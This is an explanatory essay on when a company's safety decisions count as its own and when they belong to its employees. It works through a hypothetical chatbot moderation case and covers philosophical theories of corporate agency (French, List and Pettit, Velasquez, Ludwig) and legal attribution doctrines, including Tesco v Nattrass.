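# When a company's safety decisions are its own and when they belong to its staff

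## What it means to say that a firm made a safety decision

Firms that make or run hazardous things must repeatedly choose how much harm to risk. A carmaker has to decide whether to recall a model, and an AI developer has to decide whether to release a new system or report a threatening user to the police. A safety decision is a choice to take, omit, override or abandon a measure meant to prevent harm. News reports and courts usually describe such choices as the firm's ("the company decided not to report him"), but nearly always a particular person made the decision, wrote the rule that determined it, or set up the software that made it. Philosophers ask whether a firm can decide anything in its own right. Lawyers have rules of attribution, under which a court treats an employee's act, knowledge or intention as the firm's own. Both need some distinctions that ordinary speech blurs.

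### A flagged account

A hypothetical company runs a chatbot. Software scans the conversations and flags accounts whose users seem to be planning violence. An employee then reviews each flagged conversation. Under the company's handbook, she may choose to refer the account to a manager, ban the user without referring the account, or close the flag. If she refers it, the manager may choose whether to call the police.

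The software flags a man who has written at length about hurting a former colleague. The reviewer passes the account to the manager, who reads her summary, thinks the man is venting, and bans him but calls no one. Three weeks later the man attacks the colleague and injures her badly. Who is responsible?

### Four questions

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought the word "responsible" was overworked, and he wrote a short story about a drunken sea captain to show its different senses. He distinguished four, which the chapter *Hart on Responsibility* lists as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. *Responsibility* (Tognazzini 2013) gives a more everyday example, in which a party guest knocks over an expensive vase. When the host comes in and asks who is responsible, he wants to know whose fault it was and perhaps who will pay, since he already knows, or can soon find out,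 who knocked it over.

For the flagged account, four questions need separate answers: who caused the injury, whose decision it was not to call, who is morally responsible, and who is legally liable.

Causation is the broadest of these, since an event can have many causes. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) ask only whether someone was *a* cause of an outcome. They use the "NESS" test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The man's intention, his access to the victim and the absence of any police visit sufficed for the attack. If a call would have brought officers to his door in time, the manager's failure to call was a necessary part of that set and therefore a cause. If the police would have filed the report and done nothing, it was not a cause, and nobody may ever find out what they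 would have done.

The decision seems to be the manager's, though he made it at work, with authority that the company gave him. Suppose instead that the executives had written a rule a year earlier that nobody calls the police unless a user names a date and a place. The man named neither, so the manager would only be applying the rule. The executives would have made the choice that mattered before the man opened his account.

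Small changes to the case make the answers differ more. Suppose the reviewer was skimming, and her summary left out the line in which the man gave his former colleague's address. The manager still decides not to call, and his decision may still be a cause of the injury. But he had no way of knowing what he was dismissing, and if anyone on the staff is to blame, it is the reviewer, who decided nothing about the police. Now suppose the summary was complete and the manager saw exactly how bad it looked, but he skipped the call because he wanted to go home. If the country's law puts no duty on him or the company to warn anybody, he is clearly to blame, but neither he nor the company owes the victim damages. If the man had cooled off and hurt no one, the manager's decision would have been just as bad, but it would have caused no injury. There would then be no liability, which, as Porter and colleagues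 use the term, requires actual harm.

A software fault might also have deleted the flag before any reviewer saw it. In that case, a defect in the company's system would be a cause of the injury, even though no one at the company decided anything about this man. Someone may have decided how often to test the software, but that is a separate decision, attributable to whoever made it. Claims about responsibility are clearer when they specify whether someone is responsible for a decision, an omission or the injury that followed.

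### Owing money for an act and owning the act

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, whether or not the employer was at fault. Vicarious liability is easy to mistake for attribution because in both cases the firm ends up in court over something an individual did.

In *Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024), the High Court of Australia considered a victim's claim against a diocese over sexual abuse that a priest had committed while carrying out pastoral duties. According to an account of the judgment on Mondaq, a legal news site, the majority distinguished vicarious liability from agency. In agency, one person's acts count as the acts of another who authorised them or later accepted (ratified) them. Vicarious liability makes someone liable for another person's acts without treating those acts as their own. The Australian Government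 Solicitor (2024) says that Australian courts must therefore ask whether the wrongdoer was an employee of the defendant and whether the act took place in the course or scope of that employment. The priest was neither the diocese's employee nor its agent, and the claim against the diocese failed.

Suppose the reviewer who skimmed the file breached a legal duty to the victim, and a court orders the company to pay because of that breach. The court has not found that the company skimmed the file or decided anything. A judgment against a firm is therefore poor evidence of whose decision it was unless we know the legal basis for the judgment.

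### Duties ahead and blame behind

The reviewer is responsible for reading the flags that arrive on her shift. This is true even when nothing goes wrong, and saying so doesn't blame her for anything. Tognazzini calls this role responsibility and compares it to a parent's duty to care for a child. People sometimes call such duties "moral responsibilities" too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who thinks the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine, meaning that it ought to. Here "moral responsibility" always has its backward-looking sense of being a fitting target of praise or blame for something, and a duty to prevent harm is called a duty.

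Someone who neglects a duty may become blameworthy for what follows. But Porter and colleagues point out that the other conditions for blame must also hold, so identifying who had the duty doesn't settle who is to blame. The duty may also have been a bad one to assign. They propose that a task should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support the person has, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A reviewer who gets ninety seconds per flag, and whose bonus depends on how many flags she closes, has a task that fails at least the last two criteria.

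A company can also have a duty when nobody is to blame. If no reasonable amount of testing would have caught the software fault, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the injury, but the company still has to fix the software.

### When blame is fitting

Philosophers usually call a person blameworthy for an act only if she meets two conditions, control and knowledge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Aristotle, the act must originate in the agent, so that it was up to her whether to do it, and she must be aware of what she is doing or bringing about. Both conditions presuppose that the agent has the capacity to respond to reasons. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds this capacity at the centre of Hart's work, in which a responsible agent can understand the considerations that bear on what she does and direct her behaviour accordingly.

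Control fails if someone coerces the manager, or if the company's phone system is down and he has no other way to reach the police.

Knowledge is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person plausibly must be aware of to be blameworthy: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives open to her. Philosophers dispute the details of each. They disagree, for example, about whether the manager must have foreseen this very attack or only have been able to foresee that somebody might get hurt. Many require only the second, that harm was reasonably foreseeable.

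Ignorance does not always excuse. If the manager didn't know about the address because he never opened the file, most philosophers would say that he is to blame for his ignorance and that it excuses him only partly or not at all. Some then ask whether he can be blamed for leaving the file closed unless he knew at the time that doing so was wrong. If he can't, and the same condition applies at every earlier step, much everyday blame is unjustified. Others reply that the knowledge need not be conscious, or that it is enough that he could have found out. The dispute matters for firms because several people tend to contribute to the ignorance inside them. The manager didn't know because the summary was short, the summary was short because the form has room for three lines, and somebody who left years ago designed the form.

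Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, illustrates the capacity to respond to reasons with a dog that dirties the carpet. The owner may be annoyed, but the dog isn't guilty, because it cannot grasp moral matters. Porter and colleagues also exclude AI systems from moral responsibility, but for a different reason, which is that these systems cannot choose to act otherwise. So the software that flagged the man can be a cause of what happened but cannot be to blame for it, and any blame for an automated decision must fall on people or firms.

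Even an agent who meets all these conditions may have done nothing wrong. Porter and colleagues follow the philosopher Gary Watson in separating attributability, which makes an act somebody's own, from accountability, which makes that person liable to resentment or sanction. They hold that an agent is accountable only if the agent also fell short of a duty or of the care that people can expect of each other. A manager who weighed the file carefully and guessed wrong owns the decision but may not deserve blame for it. Praise also seems to require more than decent conduct, so a company deserves little praise for calling the police about a user who has announced a bombing and its date.

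Moritz Schlick took a rival view of blame in 1930, holding that to ask who is responsible is only to ask whom to punish or reward in order to shape future conduct. On that view, we would decide whether to blame the manager or the company by asking whose conduct a penalty would change. Critics answer that the same reasoning could justify blaming the innocent whenever doing so had good effects.

### Rules, discretion and silence

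Staff discretion is an employee's freedom to choose among courses of action that the firm's rules permit. The reviewer has this discretion because the handbook allows her either to escalate a flag or not.

Suppose a company's handbook requires a reviewer to escalate every flag in which a user names an intended victim. She follows the rule if she escalates such a flag and breaks it if she closes the flag to shorten her queue. In other cases, she uses her own judgment because the handbook has no rule. For example, if the handbook covers only threats to other people and a user writes about poisoning a reservoir's fish, she might send the conversation to the company's lawyers because that seems sensible.

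Having discretion under a rule and having no rule feel the same to an employee, because she has to decide for herself either way. The difference is that when a rule uses the word "may", someone with authority has considered both courses and accepted either in advance, whereas if there is no rule, possibly no one has thought about the question. The border is not sharp, because a closing line in the handbook such as "in all other cases, use your judgement" gives staff discretion in every case the other rules don't cover, without anyone having thought any harder about those cases.

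Following a rule can also take judgement, such as deciding whether "my old boss" names a victim. *The Model of Rules* (Dworkin, 1967), an article about judges, distinguishes weak and strong senses of discretion. People have discretion in a weak sense when they must use judgement to apply a standard, or when nobody can review and reverse their decision. They have it in the strong sense when the authority over them has set no standard on the point. The manager's discretion over police calls could be any of these kinds. If the handbook requires him to call "when the danger is serious", his superiors can tell him afterwards that he misjudged the danger. If it lets him choose whether to call, they can dislike his decision but cannot say that he misapplied a standard.

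### What turns on the answer

The distinction between a firm's decisions and its staff's matters most obviously for blame. Looking only at individuals can put too much blame on one person or too little on everyone combined. Porter and colleagues describe a tendency to blame the person nearest to an accident for failures further up. Their example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. Storrs-Fox discusses the opposite problem in the British infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients. Many people each did something wrong, often something small, under pressure and with a partial view, and he doubts that their separate shares add up to the wrong that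 the patients suffered. Theories of corporate agency address whether a firm or a health service can itself be responsible for the rest.

Trust also depends on the answer. Suppose the reviewer has always escalated threats against named people, and the town's police have come to rely on hearing from the company. It matters to the police whether they are relying on the company or on her. Suppose she then resigns, and her replacement works from the same handbook, with the same freedom to escalate or not, but thinks most angry men are only talking. The calls stop, even though the company's rules have not changed.

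## Whether a firm can decide anything itself

If the town's police rely on "the company" to report threats, they rely on something that should outlast any one reviewer. Philosophers disagree about whether such a thing exists. In his doctoral thesis, *Who is responsible for corporate wrongdoing?*, Salviato (2024) distinguishes holists, who think that a firm can itself be to blame, from atomists, who think that only its members can. He also describes cases that draw people towards holism because the blame that individuals deserve seems too small for the harm. Many employees may contribute to a harm that none of them intended, or a policy may oblige an employee to do wrong, or the firm's culture may encourage it.

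However, wanting someone to blame doesn't mean that there is someone to blame, so holists also have to show that a firm is a corporate agent, something distinct from any one member that forms judgements and acts on them.

### French's decision structure

The American philosopher Peter French made the best-known early attempt in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). His argument runs roughly as follows:

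1. It is fair to hold something to account for an event only if it brought the event about through an intentional act.
2. An act is intentional if some true description of it gives the agent's reason for doing it.
3. A firm's decision structure makes it true of some employees' acts that the firm did them, for reasons of its own.
4. So firms perform intentional acts, and it is fair to hold them to account for the results.

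The second premise comes from Donald Davidson, a philosopher of action. A man who flips a switch to light a room may also alert a burglar outside. He has done one thing, which has several true descriptions. He flipped the switch and lit the room intentionally, but he didn't intentionally alert the burglar.

French applied the same idea to firms. His "corporate internal decision structure" has two parts. An organisation chart sets out who holds which position and who has authority over whom. Recognition rules, mostly the firm's procedures and policies, determine whether a decision was made in the proper way and for the firm's reasons.

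Suppose three of the executives voted for the rule that nobody calls the police unless a user names a date and a place. One wanted to spare the lawyers some work, one disliked the police, and one would have voted for anything to avoid missing a flight. If they followed the company's voting procedure, and the rule carries out a published policy of protecting users' privacy unless a danger is specific, then on French's account the company adopted the rule to protect privacy, even though none of the three had that reason. "Three people raised their hands" and "the company restricted its reports to the police" describe the same event but have different explanations.

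French concluded that firms are full moral persons, with the rights and duties that usually go with that status. The argument doesn't need so strong a conclusion, since something could be open to blame without having a right to go on existing. French revised the theory in later work. He also argued that a firm's statements need have no connection with what its employees or shareholders believe. He was objecting to Justice Antonin Scalia, who described corporate speech as the speech of many associated individuals in *Citizens United v. FEC*, a 2010 US Supreme Court case about political spending.

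Critics of the theory point out that firms often don't decide things the way their charts show. A chart may let the manager decide whether to call the police when everyone on the floor knows that he phones a vice-president first. French could answer that the real structure is the one people follow. That seems right, but it makes the third premise harder to apply, because an unwritten practice has no clear limits and employees may disagree about what it is.

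A deeper worry is where the firm's reasons come from. Somebody wrote the privacy policy, presumably for her own reasons, so an atomist can say that "the company's reason" is just her reason, recorded in the policy. To answer this, a holist would need a case in which the firm's judgement isn't the judgement of any member, past or present.

### A committee that approves what its members oppose

Christian List and Philip Pettit (*Group Agency*, 2011) found such cases in voting. Suppose an AI developer has a three-person release committee. Its rules allow a release if and only if the safety evaluation was sound and the safeguards are sufficient. The members vote as follows.

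| | The evaluation was sound | The safeguards suffice | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | yes |
| Member B | yes | no | no |
| Member C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's votes are consistent, but together they produce a majority that accepts both conditions for release and still rejects the release. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It is called the doctrinal paradox when the voters are judges deciding, for example, whether there was a contract and whether the defendant broke it.

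The committee can get out of the contradiction in two obvious ways. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the members vote only on whether to release the model, and they decide against it. Under a premise-based procedure, they vote on the two conditions and apply the rule to the results. The evaluation and the safeguards each pass by two votes to one, so the committee approves a release that B and C both oppose.

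More conditions make the gap wider. If the committee adds a third, "the monitoring works", and each member rejects a different condition, all three still pass by two votes to one. The committee then approves the release although every member thinks it should not go ahead.

Majority voting isn't the only rule with this problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule that meets three conditions always gives a group a complete and consistent set of answers. The rule must work for any consistent set of individual judgements, and it must count the members equally. It must also treat all propositions alike, so that the group's answer on each depends only on the members' answers on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way every time.

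The committee in the table gives a short proof. Let *P* be "the evaluation was sound" and *Q* be "the safeguards suffice". Two members accept *P*, two accept *Q*, and two (B and C) accept "not both *P* and *Q*". Since each statement has two supporters, a rule that counts members equally and treats propositions alike must accept all three or reject all three. If the committee accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it must accept "not *P*", "not *Q*" and "both *P* and *Q*", because it has to take a position on every question, and this is also a contradiction.

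So a group that wants consistent answers must give something up. It could let the chair decide everything, or leave questions open unless everybody agrees. If it uses the premise-based procedure, it no longer treats all propositions alike, because the members' opinions about the release itself don't count.

### How much the table proves

"The committee approved the release" can't simply mean "most of the members favoured it", and in the version with three conditions it can't even mean "some of the members favoured it". Anyone who infers the members' views from a committee's decision, or the decision from their views, may therefore be badly wrong. Choosing a procedure can also be a safety decision. Given these votes, whoever made this committee premise-based determined whether the model is released.

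None of this gives the committee a mind over and above its members. Given the three ballots and the rule, the outcome follows, and a spreadsheet could work it out. People cast the ballots and people adopted the rule. The members can also see what is coming. B thinks the evaluation was sound, but if she votes "no" on it anyway, it fails by two votes to one and there is no release. She could have stopped it alone, by misreporting her opinion about the evaluation. An atomist will say that if she knew this and voted honestly, she let the release through, and there is nothing mysterious about who did what. (Whether she ought to have lied on the ballot is another matter.)

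List and Pettit extend the example over time. Suppose the committee approves the release on Monday and on Thursday has to decide whether to tell customers that the safeguards suffice. B still doubts that they do, but the committee has accepted that they do. If B argues as though it hadn't, the committee will soon be telling customers one thing and acting on another. For others to be able to deal with the committee, it has to keep track of what it has accepted, and its members have to base some of their reasoning on its premises even where they disagree with them.

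List and Pettit think that a group which does this well enough is an agent, because they understand agency functionally. An agent has some representation of how things are and some aims, and it acts on both in a reasonably coherent way. It doesn't need a brain or an inner life. On this view, a well-run committee can be an agent even though its members are involved in every step. The committee itself can't be one if agency requires consciousness, or an intention that somebody actually has in mind.

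The argument is also hard to extend to a large company, because it concerns three people around a table who hear each other's reasons. A company with forty thousand employees doesn't keep its judgements consistent in this way, and most of its employees have never heard of the release committee. The example may show only that the committee is an agent, not the company. French's recognition rules help by explaining why a committee's verdict counts as the company's. But they link the two only through people's acceptance of a rule, which is a much weaker connection than the shared reasoning that made the committee look like an agent.

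### Pettit's three conditions

Many agents, such as the dog that dirtied the carpet in Storrs-Fox's example, have aims and act on them but aren't open to blame. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit set out three conditions an agent must meet to be fit to bear responsibility for a choice, and he argued that groups can meet all three.

The choice must be value-relevant, meaning the agent could do something good or bad, or right or wrong. The agent must be able to judge the value of the options and have access to the evidence it needs to do so. It must also be value-sensitive, with enough control to choose on the basis of its judgement. The last two conditions are close to the knowledge and control conditions that philosophers apply to individuals.

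Firms easily meet the first condition, since releasing a dangerous model is a choice that matters. For the second, Pettit relies on the account of group judgement. A committee that can vote on whether the safeguards suffice can also vote on whether releasing the model would be wrong, and so take a position on that as on anything else. Pettit thinks that firms with no procedure for raising such a question could adopt one, and that failing to do so shouldn't excuse them.

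The third condition causes the most trouble. A firm acts only through people, and each person controls her own conduct. If the manager controls whether anyone calls the police, it is hard to see what is left for the company to control.

Pettit replies with a comparison from physics. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, a particular molecule causes the crack by striking the glass at its weak point. The boiling also causes it, because at that temperature some molecule is practically certain to strike hard enough. In Pettit's terms, the boiling "programmes" for the crack and the molecule "implements" it. He thinks a firm relates to its employees in the same way. The firm arranges matters so that somebody will perform an action, and the employee who happens to be on shift performs it. Both have control, at different levels, and the employee remains answerable for her part.

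The comparison works well for some corporate acts and badly for others. If a rule forbids calls about vague threats, no manager who follows it will call about one, so the company controls the result in Pettit's sense. If the handbook leaves the choice open, one manager might call and another might not. Like water that is only warm, the company has then made the outcome possible but not likely.

### Velasquez and Rönnegard on who intends and controls

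The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez has long denied that companies are moral agents. He argues in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983) that responsibility for an act belongs to whoever originated it. To originate an act, an agent must intend it and carry it out through bodily movements that the agent directly controls. A company has no mind to form intentions and no body to move, so corporate acts originate in its employees, who have both.

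The argument is simple and rather attractive, but Velasquez sets aside negligence and omissions when he summarises it, and many safety decisions are omissions. The manager who didn't call the police made no bodily movement that constituted not calling. An atomist can surely extend the account to cover him, for instance by saying that he had direct control over his hands and left the telephone alone. But bodily movement then does little to distinguish him from a company that could have called and didn't.

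The requirement of direct bodily control also fits badly with how people judge those who act through others. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, consider someone who begs a friend to punch a rude barista. They hold that he may be responsible for the begging, but that he is responsible for the punch only if he could *make* the friend do it, for example by coercion or hypnosis. This may be right in that case, but it is less convincing for a crime boss who orders a murder. Most people would call him a murderer even if the gunman was free to refuse.

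Sentences such as "the company intends to enter the Asian market" can be useful, but Velasquez (2003) holds in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* that they attribute only "as-if" intentions. People similarly say that a thermostat "wants" the room at twenty degrees without believing that it has desires. Velasquez adds that individual members are always causally responsible for whatever a corporation does. He also says that a central argument for a separate corporate agent rests on a mistake derived from the fallacy of division, the error of assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. His causal point applies to the committee with three conditions, since it doesn't follow from the members' not favouring the release that something other than the members brought it about.

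List and Pettit would accept that much, since they don't think a group exists independently of its members. But they would object to the comparison with a thermostat. A thermostat has one response to one measurement, whereas a firm can form judgements on an indefinite range of subjects, notice that two judgements conflict, and revise one. Whether a system that does all this has real intentions, or only behaves in elaborate ways as if it does, is a question about minds in general that philosophers had not settled before anyone asked it about companies.

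David Rönnegard thinks critics can use a simpler argument. A moral agent must be autonomous, but a corporation cannot be, whatever else it can do, because its intentions come from its members. Salviato similarly denies that a firm gets the autonomy it would need from its members' combined intentions or from a structure that directs them.

Bhargava and Velasquez make the objection even while granting, for the sake of argument, that a corporation has beliefs and intentions. They compare the corporation to a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that he cannot help doing wrong. They argue that a corporation's members give it its intentions and it cannot refuse them, so it has an excuse in nearly every case.

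A holist can reply that the neuroscientist comes from outside, whereas the company consists of its members, so when they decide something by its procedures, the company decides it. A person can't refuse to do what her brain cells do either, and nobody excuses her for that reason. The atomist will answer that brain cells aren't agents, while members have minds and could have refused. Much of the dispute depends on whether this difference matters. It may help to ask whom a firm is supposed to be independent of. A manager who joined last year can't change the handbook by changing his mind, so the company has some independence from him and from each of his colleagues individually, but none from all of them together.

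Bhargava and Velasquez also ask what a corporate excuse would look like. Suppose an oil spill seems to be BP's fault, but it turns out that a mole planted by a foreign government caused it. BP is plainly not to blame. But a theory that blames the firm whenever no individual is to blame can't explain why it was a mistake to blame BP before anyone found the mole.

French can answer this. The mole broke BP's procedures and served no purpose of BP's, so the spill was never BP's act, whatever people believed at the time. Pettit can answer it too, because a firm may meet only some of his conditions. On his account, a firm that could not have obtained the relevant evidence has an excuse, just as a person would. Bhargava and Velasquez ask for a harder case, in which the firm performed the bad act but has an excuse, and the judgement behind the act wasn't simply its members' own. They say none comes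 easily to mind. The committee with three conditions seems to supply one if an outside laboratory forged the test results on which the majorities relied. The committee would then have approved a release that no member favoured, with no way of knowing about the forgery.

### Ludwig on proxies

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig thinks "the company announced a recall" can be literally true, although only individual agents make it true.

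In his review of *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, Bratman describes Ludwig as looking for continuities between two people painting a house together and the agency of corporations and nation states. When two people carry a table, both help to bring about one event, the table's movement, and no third agent is involved. "They carried the table" is true because of what each of them did.

Companies are harder, because most members have nothing to do with most of what the company does. For these cases Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, uses the idea of a proxy, a person or group whose act counts, under the right conditions, as someone else's. When lawyers file the papers, the corporation files for bankruptcy. When the Senate ratifies a treaty, the United States enters into it. *Proxy Responsibility*, an article that builds on this account, adds that there are particular reasons for acting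 through a proxy, such as the principal's lack of time, expertise or resources. (The principal is whoever the proxy acts for.)

If a company is nothing beyond its members, then its lawyers apparently act for those members, including a new cleaner and a saver who holds shares through a pension fund and has never heard of the firm. Neither of them authorised anybody to file for bankruptcy. Ludwig could reply that people who take a position in an institution accept its rules, including the rules about who acts for the whole. This is plausible for directors but less so for the saver.

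Rules can treat something as a single party even if it isn't an agent. An executor acts for a dead man's estate, and the estate can own a house and owe money, but nobody thinks it has opinions. So holists can't conclude that a company is itself an agent just because a manager acts for it. Ludwig can explain how a manager's decision comes to count as the company's while attributing all the thinking and blame to people.

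### Treating firms as responsible because it helps

One could agree with Velasquez about what firms are and still blame them. Salviato denies that firms are morally responsible but accepts treating them as if they were when that serves a socially desirable purpose. This is Schlick's view of blame, limited to firms.

The purpose is mostly prevention. Even Pettit, who thinks that firms really can be responsible, suggests in a passage quoted by Bhargava and Velasquez that holding a corporation responsible as a whole, and not only its managers, gives shareholders a reason to set up checks on the board. Shareholders in similar firms may then do the same.

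Bhargava and Velasquez answer with an argument from John Hasnas, another critic of corporate responsibility. Hasnas does not doubt that collective punishment deters, but he thinks it is unjust because it falls on people who had no part in the wrong. For example, a company that pays a large fine may dismiss cleaners who never saw a flagged account. Defenders reply that these people suffer a side effect and not a punishment, like the children of a man who goes to prison. This reply is weaker when an instrumentalist gives it, because if the company is fined to frighten its shareholders into action, their loss is not a side effect.

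The instrumental view also gives no way to determine whose decision something was. If a fine would make the next manager more careful, that is a reason to fine the company even when the last manager acted entirely on his own.

In Pettit's more ambitious version, treating a group as responsible helps to make it responsible. Parents do something like this when they scold a child who is not quite old enough to know better. A company that has been held responsible for ignoring threats may set up a body to consider them, and may then have an ability to judge and choose that it lacked before. Salviato objects that when people blame a company, only individuals respond. That is true, but it would persuade only someone who already thinks that a company isn't responding when individuals respond through procedures they have set up for the purpose.

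### Firms compared with AI systems

If having aims and pursuing them coherently is enough for agency, companies may not be the only non-human agents. List has compared firms with AI systems because both can pursue goals with some independence and cause harm for which no individual seems fully to blame. Other writers had already used the comparison to argue that machines can be responsible. Bhargava and Velasquez quote Gabriel Hallevy, who works on AI and criminal law and thinks it unreasonable to deny AI systems a status that criminal law grants to corporations.

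Bhargava and Velasquez reject the inference, because companies consist of people and act through them. They imagine software that approves mortgages in a racist pattern because a racist wrote it. The software would keep approving mortgages in the same pattern even if the programmer later gave up his racism, whereas a racist group changes when all its members give up theirs, because they will start to remove its racist policies.

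They are right that software doesn't consist of people, but the contrast is less sharp than the example suggests. Policies can last for years after everyone has stopped believing in them, like the three-line summary form that somebody designed before leaving the flagged-account company. And if the racist group is a mortgage lender that uses the software, its reformed members still have to find out what the software does and replace it.

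The comparison also raises a difficulty for List and Pettit, because a functional account that counts companies as agents can't easily exclude software that does the same things. They can accept that such software is an agent and reply that an agent isn't necessarily fit to be blamed, since Pettit's second condition requires an ability to judge right and wrong. A company can use its members' moral understanding for that, but an AI system has no members, so any such understanding would have to be its own.

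### The flagged account on each theory

The manager read the summary, thought the man was venting, and banned him without calling the police. In Velasquez and Rönnegard's view, the manager made that decision, and "the company decided not to call" is a loose way of reporting it. If the manager was only applying the rule about dates and places, the executives made the decision.

Ludwig can say that the company really declined to call, provided the manager had authority to decide for it. That is true because of what the manager did, and any blame goes to him or to others who contributed.

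On French's theory, whether the decision was the company's depends on the handbook. If the executives' rule applied, the company declined to call and had its own reason. If the manager was free to choose, the answer is less clear. He held the right position and followed the right procedure, but the policy favoured neither course, so he may not have acted for a reason that was the company's, and he certainly didn't if he skipped the call because he wanted to go home.

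List and Pettit would look for something the company itself had judged. It had judged that managers may ban a user without calling the police, but not that this man was harmless. The comparison with the flask also raises the question of whether another manager in the same position would probably have done the same thing. An instrumentalist would ask what blame might change. Blaming the manager may make the manager more nervous, while blaming the company may lead it to allow more than three lines on the form.

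As Bhargava and Velasquez point out, neither side in the debate disputes that a company cannot act without people. An inquiry into a safety decision therefore has to establish who did what, under which rule and with what information. A follower of French needs those facts to tell whether the company made the decision, and a follower of Velasquez needs them to tell which person did.

Somebody who says that a company decided something must connect that decision to the company's own rules, authority or judgement. On any of these views, it is not enough that a company can be blamed for things and that something bad has happened nearby. Bhargava and Velasquez imagine that someone has sprayed the word "ugly" on a Mondrian in a New York museum. Every visitor in the building is a moral agent, but this is no reason to accuse any particular one of them.

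An employee who knew what he was doing, and could have done otherwise, does not escape blame merely because the company he worked for is itself an agent. Writing a handbook is also a safety decision on every theory, whether the decision belongs to the company or to the people who approved the text. Courts can keep applying their rules of attribution, since the law already treats companies as legal persons even though philosophers disagree about whether they have minds.

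The theories differ most when every individual involved in an injury has a good excuse. French and Pettit can still ask whether the company is to blame, but Velasquez and Rönnegard, who blame only individuals, must accept that nobody was at fault, however terrible the injury.

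## When an employee's act or knowledge counts as the firm's

When a company is charged under a statute that makes it a crime to "knowingly" ignore a danger, the court has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. Judges, legislatures and scholars have proposed several tests, mostly while dealing with other problems, such as mispriced washing powder and unreported cash withdrawals. These tests often produce different results for the same employee.

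### Authority and role

In the law of agency, an employee's act is the company's if the company authorised her to do acts of that kind on its behalf. The authority can be express, as when a handbook lets a manager call the police, or implied by the job, as when a purchasing manager places orders. An employee's act also binds the company if she has apparent authority, meaning that the company led an outsider to reasonably believe she could act for it. This holds even if the company had privately forbidden her to. The belief has to come from something the company said or did, so an employee can't create apparent authority merely by claiming to have it.

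Like Ludwig's account of proxies, the test starts from the fact that a principal often needs others to act for it. The test works well for contracts, but less well for identifying who made a decision. Suppose a sales director promises a school that the company will report every threat against its pupils. The company has forbidden such promises, but the school has no way of knowing that. Holding the company to the promise protects the school, although the company never decided to make it.

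A company can also ratify an unauthorised act, which means that somebody with the power to authorise it accepts it afterwards, knowing the important facts. The employee must have acted on the company's behalf, and the company must accept the whole act, not just the parts that benefit it. Keeping the proceeds can count as acceptance. Agency law then treats the act as if the company had authorised it from the start. If a night reviewer phones the police without permission, and the executives read the file in the morning and confirm the report, the report counts as the company's from the time of the call. This fiction is useful for settling rights between the company and outsiders, but it fits criminal law badly, because guilt normally depends on what the defendant did and thought at the time.

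An employer may be vicariously liable for a wrong that nobody authorised or ratified. British courts ask whether the wrongdoer was an employee, or in a position much like one, and whether the wrong was closely connected with the work. (In *Bird v DP*, Australia's High Court refused to extend vicarious liability beyond employees.) In 2014 an auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, who resented a disciplinary warning, put the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. Britain's highest court held in 2020 that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because the auditor was pursuing a private vendetta and not his employer's business. If he had carelessly leaked the data while sending it to the company's accountants, Morrisons might well have been liable.

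### The directing mind and *Tesco v Nattrass*

English criminal courts wanted a narrower test than agency, and they took one from a 1915 civil case about a ship that ran aground and lost its cargo. The company that owned the ship could avoid paying only if the loss happened without its "actual fault". Viscount Haldane reasoned that a company has no mind of its own, so the court must look for the person who is its "directing mind and will". Under this test, an act or state of mind is the company's own if it belongs to somebody who manages the company itself. That normally means the board, the managing director and perhaps a few other senior officers. It also includes anyone to whom the board has delegated part of its management, with full freedom to act without instructions.

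The leading case on how junior an employee can be and still count as the company is the House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). In September 1969 a poster in the window of Tesco's shop in Northwich, Cheshire, offered giant packets of Radiant washing powder at 2s 11d, a shilling below the normal price. The offer applied only to specially marked packets. One evening these ran out, and a shop assistant, Miss Rogers, filled the shelf with ordinary packets. She didn't tell the manager, Mr Clement, who thought he still had four full cases of the special ones, though the cases were empty. Next morning Clement wrote "All special offers O.K." in the shop's record book without checking the shelf. A pensioner, Thomas Coane, then looked for a packet at the lower price, had to pay the higher one, and complained to an inspector.

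The Trade Descriptions Act 1968 made it an offence to indicate a price lower than the real one, even if nobody meant to mislead. The magistrates fined Tesco £25 and costs. But under the Act, a defendant had a defence if it could prove that the offence was due to "another person", an accident or something similar, and that it had itself taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Tesco blamed Clement and relied on its system of supervision.

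The courts first had to decide whether a company's own shop manager could be "another person". The magistrates thought not, because Clement represented Tesco when he supervised his staff. The appeal court disagreed, and by the time the case reached the Lords the prosecutor had accepted that a shop manager could be "another person". When the defendant is a company, the term can cover anybody except the directors and officers who run it, so it could cover Clement, who ran one shop out of several hundred.

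The remaining question was whether Tesco had taken proper precautions. Clement had plainly not been diligent, and the lower appeal court upheld the conviction because it thought Tesco had delegated its duty of care for that shop to him, which would have made his lapse Tesco's. The Lords held that Tesco had not delegated its duty, which was to set up an efficient system and see that it operated properly. The magistrates had found that Tesco did this. Clement had attended a six-day management course and a half-day course on the Act itself. An inspector responsible for only six to eight shops visited him every week, an area controller supervised the inspector, and a regional director supervised the controller. Lord Morris described Clement as a cog in a machine that others had devised. He was one of the people whose mistakes the system was meant to prevent.

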